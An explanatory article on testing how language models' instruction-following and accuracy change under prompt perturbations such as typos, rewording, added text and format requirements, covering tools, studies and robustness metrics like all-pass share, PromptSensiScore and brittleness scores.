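# Testing how well language models follow prompts that contain typos, rewording, added text and format requirements

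## What a perturbation test measures and how it is run

A perturbation test measures how much a language model's behaviour depends on the exact form of a request. The tester takes a prompt that the model already handles well, makes a small, controlled change, such as a typo, a new wording or an added format requirement, and checks whether the response still follows the prompt. Testers do this because real users' text contains typos, uneven capitals and improvised formatting, while most test questions contain none of these. Tran (2026) makes this point in *perturber*, which describes an IBM tool for making such changes.

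### Prompts, tokens and scores

A language model is a program that continues text. The prompt is the text a person gives it, and the response is the text it produces. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software running the model picks one. This repeats until the response ends. The pick is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different responses on different runs. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, removes most of this variation.

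An edit that fully preserves a prompt's meaning can still change the model's input, because the model receives text as tokens. A human reader recognizes "slepe" as a misspelling of "sleep", but the two spellings reach the model as different tokens. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* that a mistyped letter can break a familiar word into rare fragments, whereas a filler such as "um" mostly adds familiar tokens and leaves the others unchanged. A tester has to measure whether the new input changes the result.

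The behaviour being tested is instruction-following, which means doing what a prompt asks, including meeting any stated constraints on content, length and format. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a set of questions or tasks (items) with a rule for scoring each response. For instance, IFEval has 541 prompts whose constraints a program can check. A model's clean score is the share of items it passes on the original prompts.

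### One request in six versions

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, illustrate their method with a request for a blog post about sleeping well. The table shows a shortened form of that request with five changes of the kinds testers make. JSON, in the last row, is a text format with labelled fields that programs can read.

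| Version | Prompt | What the response should do |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Write a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words. | Discuss sleep in 400 words or more |
| Typo | Write a blog psot about sleep with at least 400 words. | Pass the same check |
| Rewording | Write a blog-style article on sleep. It should run to 400 words or more. | Pass the same check |
| Irrelevant sentence | My neighbour has just painted her fence. Write a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words. | Pass the same check |
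| New limit | Write a blog post about sleep with at least 450 words. | Pass a new check: 450 words or more |
| JSON | Write a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words. Return it as JSON with a title field and a text field. | Pass the same check, with writing no worse than before, in valid JSON |

The typo, the rewording and the sentence about the fence are meaning-preserving changes, which means they don't alter the task or its correct answer. The response should therefore still pass the check it passed before. Two blog posts about sleep will differ even when the prompts are identical, so the tester compares the results of the check rather than the texts. Suppose the model writes 430 words for the original prompt and 370 for the version with the typo. The second response fails, although the user wanted the same thing and the model can evidently meet the request. One such failure is weak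 evidence, because a model that tends to write about 400 words will land on either side of the limit by chance. If this happens across many items, the model's success depends on surface details that should not matter.

Under the new limit, an *unchanged* response can be wrong. A 430-word post passes with the original prompt and all three meaning-preserving versions, then fails when the limit moves to 450. The model may have ignored the number and written its usual length, in which case it passed earlier by chance, and no typo would have revealed this. Or the new request may be harder. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, point out that a lower score is expected when a change makes the task more complex.

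Dong and colleagues ran a pilot experiment that helps separate these readings. They gave the small model Qwen3-8B 48 writing prompts with word limits from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, and found that raising the limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make the model fail many items. Greater difficulty is a poor explanation, because any text that satisfies the first limit also satisfies the second.

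A new word limit changes the request slightly, so the response should change too. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) makes larger changes, removing a needed fact from a maths problem or building the problem on an impossible premise. The model should then refuse or point out the flaw, and it fails if it confidently produces a number.

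The JSON version keeps the original task and adds a format requirement. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) argue that such a requirement should not affect performance on the task, because a format governs presentation and not content. They found that many open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run) nevertheless perform worse, while most recent closed models show little or no loss. A tester needs to distinguish broken JSON from valid JSON that contains a worse post. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure the loss in content quality, so when a program could not parse a response on their reasoning tasks, they tried to extract the answer by other means before marking it wrong. Even a real loss of quality doesn't necessarily mean that the model misunderstood the prompt. The loss may come from writing and formatting at once, or from constrained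 decoding, in which software blocks every next token that would break the format.

An added sentence can test different things, depending on what the tester scores. Dong and colleagues add a request for plain text with blank lines between paragraphs, but score the response only on the original word limit. The format request is therefore a distractor, meaning it should not affect whether the model meets the original request. To study whether the format makes the writing worse, a tester would also have to score the writing.

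### The five steps of a test

The first step is to choose the test items. A model cannot do worse on an item it already fails in the original wording, so it helps to use items the model mostly passes before they are altered. Dong and colleagues picked IFEval partly because GPT-5 passed 95.9% of it. Golsefid expanded 100 grade-school maths problems into 4,473 tests. The choice of items also limits what the results can show. Zhu and colleagues found that typos lowered accuracy much more on multi-step maths than on yes/no questions about a passage, so a test using only one of these tasks would have given an unrepresentative result.

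Next the tester makes the variants, either by rule (swap two letters, double a space) or by having another language model rewrite the prompt. Making one change at a time makes it easier to tell what caused a drop in performance. Tran's tool offers 68 perturbations, applies exactly one per call, and includes a control that returns the text unchanged. The tester must also decide how much of the prompt to change. Zhu and colleagues altered 5, 10, 20 or 30% of the words.

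The third step is to find faulty variants. A typo that turns "400" into "4000" changes the request, and an added sentence that asks for something short contradicts the original request. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, accept a change as meaning-preserving if it neither alters the expected answer nor removes information that the question needs. If a variant is meant to change the request, the scoring rule has to change too, or a correct response of around 450 words will be scored by the wrong rule. Checking matters because a failure caused by a faulty variant looks the same as one caused by the model. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a study that ran more than 560,000 groups of related prompts on three models, identifies false alarms as a major unsolved problem.

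The tester then runs the model on the originals and the variants under the same settings and scores the responses. A program can count the words in the blog post or compare the answer to a maths problem with the correct one. Golsefid accepts an answer within 0.1% of the correct one. Scoring the quality of writing usually requires an LLM judge, a language model that grades the response.

Chance is harder to control. Zhu and colleagues used greedy decoding, but some commercial models do not allow it. Testers normally request it through the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 reject any value except the default. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 accepts the setting only when reasoning is off, and older GPT-5 models do not accept it. On such models, testers can run each prompt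 several times instead. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once. Some of the variation they attribute to wording may therefore be due to chance, so they treat it as an upper bound.

Last, the tester combines the results. The simplest summary is the drop, which is the clean score minus the score on the perturbed prompts, but it can hide many changes in individual results. For example, suppose a model passes 90 of 100 items in their original wording. With a typo added, it fails eight of those but passes six of the ten it had failed, so it now passes 88. The drop is only two points, although 14 items have flipped between pass and fail. Tran reports a real case in which swapping easily confused words left accuracy almost unchanged on every model tested, while around fifty answers changed on each.

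Researchers often call tests like these "dynamic". Chen and colleagues define a dynamic benchmark as a dataset together with a transformation that modifies it during testing. Perturbation tests are dynamic in this sense because the tester generates the variants for the test instead of taking them from a fixed list. Researchers also use the word for benchmarks that collect questions more recent than the model's training data. A dynamic test can still be repeatable. Tran's rule-based perturbations, for example, produce identical text every time if given the same seed (the number that starts a random generator). Once researchers publish their variants, anyone who reuses the file is running a fixed test.

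### From CheckList to tests of prompts

The idea comes from a software testing method called metamorphic testing. Engineers often don't know the correct output of a program for a given input, but they can still say how two outputs should relate. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as checking relations among several related runs instead of checking each output against a known answer.

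*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language systems with a method called CheckList. Systems at the time mostly assigned labels, such as positive or negative for a tweet. CheckList's invariance tests make a change that should not affect the label, such as adding a typo. Its directional tests make a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the system rate the tweet as more positive. These two kinds of test correspond to the first two expectations in the blog-post example, but neither corresponds to the JSON case.

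Systems already on sale performed poorly. Across three commercial sentiment classifiers and two research models, swapping two neighbouring letters changed between 3.8% and 10.4% of predictions. Adding random web addresses or user names changed as many as 24.8% of predictions by Amazon's system. Adding negative phrases to tweets made Google's system rate them as more positive 34.6% of the time. Even a Microsoft team that had already tested its own system extensively found many unknown bugs in a session of about five hours.

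Later researchers applied the method to prompts. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's perturbations to large language models, and by November 2025 *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* had catalogued 191 relations that a tester could check. Scoring became harder, because a tester can easily see whether a label has changed but must check each open-ended response before comparing it with another.

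### Why a clean score can mislead

CheckList also showed that a high benchmark score does not guarantee that a model handles small input changes reliably. The two research models had beaten human accuracy on a duplicate-question benchmark, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Swapping two letters still changed 18.2% of one model's predictions and 12.0% of the other's. The clean score did not reflect this sensitivity because it covered only one wording of each item.

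The model may also have seen that wording before. Developers train models on public text, which can include public benchmarks, so a pass may partly reflect memory. New variants reduce this problem but don't remove it. Chen and colleagues also count a reworded copy of a test question in the training data as contamination. By the same logic, lightly rewording a question the model has memorised hardly makes it new.

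Current models can score much lower when tested on several wordings instead of one. GPT-5 scores 95.9% on IFEval, but about 78% when an item counts only if the model passes all ten of a set of closely related prompts, as Dong and colleagues require. Part of this drop comes from requiring ten successes, since a model with an independent 98% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 82% of the time. Some of the ten prompts also change the request, so the 78% figure mixes the first two expectations.

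The arithmetic affects comparisons between models less, because every model faces the same rule, but these comparisons also shift. Gemma-3-IT-27B, an open-weight model from Google, ranks 17th on the original IFEval prompts and 7th under the all-ten rule. Romanou and colleagues found that a single perturbation changed the models' relative ranking in 63% of cases. Someone choosing between two models by their scores on clean prompts could therefore pick the one that handles ordinary typing less well.

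## Making prompt variants and checking that the task is unchanged

Testers can edit prompts by rule, usually at random places, or have a language model rewrite them. They can also search through many edits for the one that lowers the tested model's score the most.

The method used to make the variants determines what the score measures. Random edits give an estimate of the average effect of one kind of change. Model-written rewrites show how well the model performs on other plausible phrasings. A search looks for the variant that lowers the score most. A model could lose two points under random typos and thirty under typos chosen to lower its score, and both figures would be correct.

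### Edits made by rule

Rule-based edits are easy to make and repeat. Most of the 68 perturbations in Tran's IBM tool, perturber, are rule-based. The table gives an example from each of the tool's 11 families.

| Family | One of its changes |
|---|---|
| Control | Return the text unchanged |
| Word level | "don't" becomes "dont" |
| Character | "hello" becomes "hll" |
| Formatting | Numbered list markers become dashes |
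| Schema | Reorder the fields in a JSON Schema, a file that describes what a JSON response must contain |
| Normalization | "e.g." becomes "for example" |
| Padding | Add line breaks before and after the text |
| Context | Put a phrase expressing urgency before the request |
| Paraphrasing | Translate the text into another language and back |
| Reasoning | Restate the question with a double negative |
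| Adversarial | Hide an instruction in invisible characters |

Eight of the 68, including the hidden instructions in the last row, can change the task. Tran labels these eight out of scope so that testers can exclude them from a robustness test.

Every rule-based perturbation gave repeatable output in 20 runs with each of five seeds, and the median call took 23.8 microseconds. At that speed, generating a million variants takes about 24 seconds, so nearly all of the test's time goes to running the model on them.

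A tester can combine two changes by applying the second to the output of the first, but the order affects the result. Putting "hello world" in title case and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while merging first gives "Helloworld". A study that combines changes therefore has to report their order as well as their seeds.

Different studies also use the same name for different edits. Under the default settings Romanou and colleagues used for Brittlebench, each word in a question has a 50% chance of getting a typo. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* altered at most 30% of the words. A model could look less robust in the first study just because the text was more damaged. Tran's main argument for a shared catalogue is that two studies using the same entry apply the same change.

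Heavy settings also make a test a poorer guide to a model's typical behaviour. A test with random typos measures the average effect of the edits it makes, and few people mistype half their words. Tran's catalogue has one entry for random typos and another that imitates human ones, such as keyboard slips, common misspellings and missed spaces. The second is closer to real typing, but the tester still has to choose how often the typos occur.

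### Rewriting by a language model

Whole sentences are hard to rephrase with rules, but a language model can turn the request for a blog post about sleep into a casual message or a formal brief while keeping the 400-word minimum. Sixteen of perturber's changes use a language model, including ones that shift a text into legal or childlike language, restructure its grammar or make it wordier.

Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o write three kinds of paraphrase: one with new vocabulary, one with new sentence structure and one with no restrictions. Three AI experts then rated the paraphrases from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. To check that the experts were using the whole scale, the researchers mixed in a few deliberately bad paraphrases, about 5% of the sample.

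Each rewrite requires a call to a language model, which is far slower than applying a rule. The output can also differ between calls, so Tran excludes rewrites from the tool's guarantee of repeatability. To repeat a test, the tester has to save the rewritten prompts.

The variants also have the style of the model that wrote them. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrase may be easier to answer than the original because it standardizes the language. If so, a small drop in performance on such paraphrases is weak evidence of how well a model handles prompts from people who write unclearly.

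A rewriting model can also change the question without anyone noticing. In one of Tran's examples, a model rewrote "What is the capital of France" as a question that begins "Why did the capital of France". The LLM judge accepted the rewrite as having the same meaning, although "Paris" is unlikely to be the answer to a question that begins that way.

### Searching for the most harmful change

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), originally named PromptBench, is the best-known early use of search on prompts. It altered only the general instruction that comes before each question or text, so one damaged instruction could cause errors across a whole dataset.

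Let P be the clean instruction, x a sample from the dataset, y its correct answer, f the model, L a measure of the model's error, and C the set of allowed changes. The search looks for the change δ in C that maximizes the sum of L(f(P + δ, x), y) over all samples. In practice, a program makes an edit, measures how much the model's score falls, and uses the result to choose the next edit.

The researchers changed prompts at four levels. One of their clean prompts began "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem". At the character level, "instructor" became "iestructor" and "answer" became "answex". At the word level, a program replaced words with supposed synonyms, so that "answer" became "sum" in one version and "address" in another. At the sentence level, the researchers appended irrelevant text, such as "and false is not true" or a random string of letters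 and digits. At the semantic level, GPT-4 wrote prompts in six languages and Google Translate turned them into English, which produced wordings such as "Compute the result of". These last variants are more like rewrites by a model than the results of a search that proceeds edit by edit.

Word-level changes lowered the models' scores the most, on average by about a third of their scores on the original prompts. Character-level and semantic changes lowered them by about a fifth, and added sentences by a little over a tenth. The models included ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Vicuna, all from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are now of historical interest.

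The method is still expensive. Finding one harmful prompt took about 100 passes over the data on average, so the researchers had to use samples of most datasets. They considered a search on GPT-4 too expensive and instead tested it with the prompts they had found for ChatGPT. GPT-4 lost 8% of its clean score and ChatGPT lost 18%, but this is not a fair comparison of worst cases because, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge, prompts chosen to harm ChatGPT may transfer poorly to another model.

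Even a full search may miss the worst case. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compared the search methods of two programs that swap words for synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Under the same rules about which swaps to allow, TextFooler's method fooled the classifier on 91.1% of reviews, using 77 queries to the classifier per review. GeneticAttack's method fooled it on 95.0%, using about 3,200. A score from such a search therefore depends partly on how much computing the tester uses.

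A search is also more likely than a random rule to produce faulty variants. Random edits change the task only occasionally, but a search keeps any edit that makes the model give the "wrong" answer, and changing the question is an effective way to do that. For instance, TextFooler turned a film that delivers "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into one that delivers "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, but many human readers would do the same.

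Morris and colleagues measured how common this was. For each program and dataset, they took 100 edits that had made a model give a wrong answer and asked ten people per edit whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). The wording of the question matters because people asked whether two texts are "similar", as in earlier studies, tend to say yes when most of the words match, even if the meaning has changed.

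Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. The program represents words and sentences as lists of numbers and scores how close two of them are, up to a maximum of 1. The researchers raised the minimum score for a swapped word from 0.5 to 0.9, required at least 0.98 for the whole passage, and added a grammar checker. With these changes, people agreed, on average, that the edits preserved the meaning. The share of texts on which TextFooler could fool the classifier fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset. The original success rates had greatly overstated how easily a true synonym could fool these classifiers, although some of the lost cases may have been valid, because strict limits also rule out some harmless swaps.

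PromptRobust came three years later and used TextFooler with a minimum word score of 0.6, much closer to the old setting than to the strict one. Five volunteers compared 100 altered prompts with their originals and found at least 85% acceptable. Leaving out the unacceptable prompts reduced the average loss from word-level changes by only about two percentage points. This offers little reassurance because the volunteers were not strict. The prompts they accepted included "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with", a garbled version of a request to solve a question.

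### Same answer or same meaning

Random edits need checking too, and two teams that did so in 2026 reported very different figures.

| Check | What the judge had to decide | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues, four word-level changes | Can a reader still reach the same answer? | 99.8% |
| Tran, word-level changes | Is the meaning the same? | 74% |
| Tran, all in-scope changes | Is the meaning the same? | 67% on average |
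| Tran, changes that alter the content | Is the meaning the same? | 15% on average |

Romanou and colleagues concentrated on the four changes they thought most likely to damage a question: typos, merged words, split words and the deletion of common words such as "of" and "to". They used GPT-5 to check whether each edit had removed or changed something crucial, so that the question no longer reliably led to the same answer. GPT-5 compared 100 altered questions with their originals for each change on each of six benchmarks, 2,400 pairs in all, and flagged five. Some of these edits had split a phrase like "greater than" or deleted a small word that linked two quantities. The researchers had kept typos out of equations, which may have prevented more such cases.

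The 99.8% figure probably overstates how many variants are sound. Three human experts judged a smaller sample, and GPT-5's verdicts matched theirs in 94% of cases. If GPT-5 flagged as few of those cases as it did overall, the experts must have flagged about 6% of them. The experts also agreed with one another only 89% of the time, which would be unlikely if nearly every variant were clearly sound.

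The difference matters because each faulty variant can turn at most one pass into a failure. Faulty variants can therefore account for at most 0.2 points of a drop if 0.2% of variants are faulty, but up to 6 points if 6% are. The models in Brittlebench lost about 6 to 9 points under the most harmful word-level change. Faulty variants probably account for much less than 6 points of that, since a model may still guess the intended question, but the 99.8% figure alone does not show that their effect is negligible.

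Tran used a different language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to judge whether the original and the variant meant the same. It accepted 100% of the changes to formatting, padding and equivalent forms such as quotation marks. A judge might approve such pairs just because they look nearly identical, so Tran also measured how many characters each edit changed. Paraphrases changed much of the text and the judge still accepted many of them, which suggests it was not just comparing spellings. As a control, Tran included changes meant to alter the content, such as hidden instructions, and the judge accepted only 15% of those.

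Some kinds of edits lower Tran's other figures. Putting a persona or an emotional plea before a question changes the message, so the judge often rejected it, even though the correct answer stays the same. The average also includes edits much harsher than typos, such as removing vowels or replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. The check used only 313 pairs made from six short texts, fewer than five pairs per perturbation. Tran presents it as a demonstration that the method works, and the 74% and 67% are too uncertain to serve as error rates.

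The source texts also differ. The Brittlebench questions have known answers, so a judge can check whether a variant still has the same answer. One of Tran's six texts is the sentence about the quick brown fox, which has no answer, so only its meaning can be compared.

Neither preserving the meaning nor preserving the correct answer is the right criterion for every test. Morris and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a passage is in modern or older English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Adding "I'm desperate" before a maths problem changes the message but not the answer.

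For a multiple-choice question, checking that the correct answer stays the same is usually enough. Open-ended requests need more care. If a rewrite turns the blog-post request into legal language, a 400-word response still passes the original length check, but the user may now reasonably expect a more formal post. A tester can therefore treat the two prompts as equivalent when scoring only length, but not when scoring the quality of the writing.

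### New items for every run

All the methods so far start from existing questions. If the model was trained on those questions, adding typos or rewording them does little to make them unfamiliar, so a tester who wants questions outside the training data has to generate new ones.

*DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. For an arithmetic problem, its program builds a random tree with numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation, such as addition, at each point where branches meet. It then describes the tree in steps, such as "The value of A is 5. The value of B is 3. C is the sum of A and B," and asks for the value at the root. Because the program can calculate this value itself, every problem comes with a reliable answer.

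Repeats are extremely unlikely. With six possible operations at each of seven joints and ten possible numbers at each of eight ends, two random trees match with probability 1/(6⁷ × 10⁸), or about 4 in 100 trillion. The paper gives a lower figure. The tester can make the problems harder by making the tree deeper or wider.

Generating new test items prevents a model from memorizing them, but the model can still learn the type of problem. When Zhu, Chen and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on problems from their generator, it improved on all seven of their tasks. A developer could do the same with a public generator and raise the score without improving the model much in other respects.

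Four small models scored zero on every DyVal task, which suggests that they failed to follow instructions and gave no usable answer in the required format. Some of the tasks have only two possible answers, true and false, so guessing would get about half of those right. The researchers suggest that contamination may explain why some of these models had done so well on older benchmarks, but a failure to follow instructions is weak evidence of memorization.

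Generating new problems for each run makes scores harder to compare. Zhu, Chen and colleagues warn of this and used 500 problems per set and three random seeds to reduce the effect. If a model can solve 80% of the problems the generator might produce, its score on 500 of them has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Two runs of the same model on separate sets will therefore differ by more than five points about one time in twenty. Averaging over three sets reduces the standard error to about one point. To compare two models, it is better to generate one set, save it and give it to both.

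Rankings can shift as well. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) compared the order of models on its own changing test with their order on two fixed benchmarks and found correlations of only about 0.65 to 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. It attributes the gap to contamination, citing its finding that models could fill in missing parts of the public benchmarks' questions far more often than those of its private ones. Contamination probably isn't the whole explanation, since tests with different questions may rank models differently anyway.

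Generated items can be faulty too. *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (2025) criticizes most earlier generators because their answers are hard to verify, and instead uses items that a program can check. Zhu, Chen and colleagues likewise chose not to have GPT-4 turn their plain descriptions into more natural stories, because the resulting problems would have been hard to verify. A generator that guarantees correct answers therefore tends to produce stilted text, unlike the requests of real users.

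Whether to use new or fixed items depends on the purpose of the test. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of AI systems that fix software bugs, recommends fixed benchmarks for comparing methods and changing ones for judging the latest models when contamination is the main worry. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) suggests keeping some items fixed so that results remain comparable over time, hiding and regularly replacing others, and dating each release.

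A tester can generate new questions, save them, and make the prompt variants from the saved copies. The model is unlikely to have seen the questions before, and each variant has an unaltered original to compare it with.

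## Calculating robustness from a table of results

The results of a perturbation test form a table with a row for each item and a column for each variant. Researchers calculate robustness scores from this table in several ways, and a model can look reliable on one score and erratic on another. The table below is an invented example with four maths questions, each in four versions: the clean original, one with typos, one with padding (here, quotation marks at both ends) and one reworded. A 1 means the model passed and a 0 means it failed.

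| Item | Clean | Typos | Padding | Rewording | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Column average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.625 |

The simplest scores come straight from the rows and columns.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | Passes in the clean column, 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
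| Mean | Passes in the whole table, 10 of 16 | 0.625 |
| Worst variant | Passes in the lowest column (padding), 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Spread | Highest column minus lowest, 1.00 − 0.25 | 0.75 |
| All-pass share | Items that pass in every version (only A), 1 of 4 | 0.25 |

The model passes 7 of the 12 perturbed prompts, or 58.3%, so the drop from its clean score is 16.7 points.

### Choosing between the mean, the worst case and all-pass

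The mean estimates how often the model succeeds when a user's wording is picked at random from the tester's list. It suits a developer who wants to describe a model's general performance. It also depends on what is in the list, so without the rewording column, the mean in the table would be 0.50.

The worst variant matters when one wording applies to every request. An app might put all its users' questions into a fixed template, and if the model handles that template badly, every user gets worse answers.

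The all-pass share is useful when many people ask the same question in their own words and each needs a correct answer. For example, a customer service system should explain the refund rules correctly however the customer phrases the question.

In the table, the worst variant's score and the all-pass share are both 0.25, because the only item that passes with padding also passes everywhere else. The two figures can differ widely. If each of the four items failed in exactly one version, a different one for each item, every column would score 0.75 and the all-pass share would be zero. Adding variants can lower the all-pass share but never raise it, so it is comparable between models only when they are tested on the same set.

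In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report both the all-pass share and the share of items that pass in at least one version, which is 1.00 in the table. They treat the second share as an approximate upper limit on what the model knows, but lucky guesses can inflate it. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of picking the right one for at least one of ten wordings. Their questions mostly required open answers, which are harder to guess.

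Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that the purpose of an evaluation should decide the score. They tested models on 39 tasks, most of them with well over a hundred wordings of the task's instruction. If ε(i) is a model's score with instruction i, their scores are:

- Maximum: MaxP = the highest ε(i). This suits a developer who can search for the best instruction and then keep it.
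- Average: AvgP = the mean of all ε(i). This suits the developer of a general-purpose model.
- Saturation: Sat = 1 − (MaxP − AvgP). This is high when the average instruction works nearly as well as the best one.
- Combined: CPS = Sat × MaxP. This suits someone choosing a model for many different applications.

On a task about rhyming words, the small models Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B shared first place with a maximum of 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15. Falcon's saturation was therefore 0.43 and its combined score 0.32. A developer with time to find the right instruction could have used either model, but most people writing their own instructions would have got poor results.

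The case for using many prompts rests on how unpredictably wording affects scores. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction to write a word without a certain letter lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46, so no single instruction would have been fair to both. In a smaller test on four OpenAI models, the benchmark's own wording scored higher than the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases, so it was not neutral either. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the sizes of the effects are out of date, but the reasoning still holds for any model that reacts to wording.

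### Changes that cancel out

In the worked table, the perturbed versions cause three losses (B with padding, C with typos and with padding) and one gain (D with rewording). The gain cancels one loss, so the drop reflects a net loss of two, although four results changed.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in Tran's test of easily confused words, such as "their" for "there". If all fifty or so answers that changed on each model switched between right and wrong, about 25 went from right to wrong and about 25 went the other way. Tran took the answer option the model ranked highest instead of having it generate text, so random token sampling cannot explain the changes.

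Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern with paraphrases. GPT-4o's accuracy on a sample of competition maths problems was the same whether they used the original wording or the majority result across all wordings. But the two results differed on 9.7% of the problems, so equal numbers of problems improved and got worse.

Their largest mismatch with no change in accuracy is 23%, but it came from factual questions, where they also count a switch between a wrong answer and no answer as a mismatch. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, answered no questions correctly on the factual benchmark SimpleQA and still had a mismatch of 9.1%. The 23% therefore shows that the model's behaviour changed, but not necessarily that it switched between right and wrong answers.

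To count changes that a mean hides, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, compare every pair of versions of the same item. For one item:

S = sum of |Y(i) − Y(j)| over all pairs of versions ÷ number of pairs

Here Y(i) is the result for version i. The PromptSensiScore is the average of S over all items. Each item's four versions make six pairs. Item A has no pairs with different results, B and D have three each, and C has four, so the item scores are 0, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.67, and the average is 0.42. This means that if someone picks an item and two of its versions at random, there is a 42% chance that the model passes one and fails the other.

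Zhuo and colleagues generally consider a score below 0.1 to indicate high robustness, but say that some uses, such as help with coding, may need greater robustness. The formula also works when an LLM judge gives each response a quality score between 0 and 1, so it can be used for open-ended writing.

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, measure whether a model agrees with itself, so their test needs no answer key. The tester writes k paraphrases of a prompt, runs each with greedy decoding and finds the most common answer:

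PC@k = number of responses that give the most common answer ÷ k

A prompt's paraphrase consistency is the share of its wordings that produce the most common answer, and a model's score is the average over all prompts. This score can't be calculated from a table of passes and failures, because the table doesn't show whether the wrong answers match. Item D has one pass and three failures, so its consistency would be 0.75 if the failures were all the same wrong number and 0.25 if they were three different numbers.

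A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. When asked for the largest planet in ten different ways, Qwen3-0.6B gave answers that included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and scored 0.20 for consistency. A compressed version of the model answered "the largest planet is the sun" six times and scored 0.60. Flouro and Chadwick therefore recommend always reporting accuracy alongside consistency.

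The score also depends on how the answers are formatted. Flouro and Chadwick observed that the uncompressed model varied its answer format on maths problems. If "12" and "The answer is 12" count as different answers, the model looks less consistent than it is, so a tester should extract the final answer before counting. The method is of little use for open-ended requests such as the blog post about sleep.

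### Splitting the variance

Some items are simply harder than others, so results would vary even if wording had no effect. Romanou and colleagues separate the two sources of variation with a standard formula, the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

Y is the result in one cell of the table. V_item, the variance of the row averages, is large when the model does well on some items and poorly on others. V_prompt, the average variance within a row, is large when the model passes some versions of the same item and fails others.

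For results of 0 and 1 with mean p, the total variance is p(1 − p), so the worked table gives 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. The row averages are 1.00, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, and their variance is 0.078. The variances within the rows are 0, 0.1875, 0.25 and 0.1875, and their average is 0.156. The two parts add up to the total:

0.234 = 0.078 + 0.156

The brittleness score is the share of the total variance that arises within items, V_prompt ÷ Var(Y), which is 0.67 here. To score a model on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up V_prompt across the benchmarks and divide by the sum of their total variances. Benchmarks on which the model's results vary more therefore get more weight.

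The brittleness score has a serious weakness: it can be high even when wording has no effect on the model. Suppose a model answers true/false questions by tossing a coin, so that it is right half the time whatever the wording. The total variance is 0.25. With k versions of each question, the row averages differ only by luck, and their variance is about 0.25/k. The brittleness score is then about 1 − 1/k, which is 0.75 with four versions, 0.95 with twenty, and approaches 1 as the number of versions grows. Even with four versions, the guesser looks more brittle than the model in the worked table.

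Running each version several times fixes this. Romanou and colleagues derive a formula with a third part, V_run, for the variance between repeated runs of the same prompt. With enough runs, V_run would account for nearly all of the guesser's variance. But they ran each prompt only once, so their published scores use the two-part formula.

A model's results can vary substantially between runs of the same prompt. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports that differences between items accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance in models' results on a coding benchmark. The remaining 5% to 41% came from differences between runs of the same item, without any rewording.

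A model that almost never fails can also get a high brittleness score. Suppose a model fails one of 400 prompts, made up of 100 items in four versions each. Its total variance is tiny, but three-quarters of it comes from differences between the versions of one item, so the brittleness score is 0.75. The PromptSensiScore for the same results is only 0.005. When results are scored pass or fail, the PromptSensiScore equals V_prompt multiplied by a constant that depends on the number of versions (8/3 for four), and it does not divide by the total variance. A brittleness score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives V_prompt.

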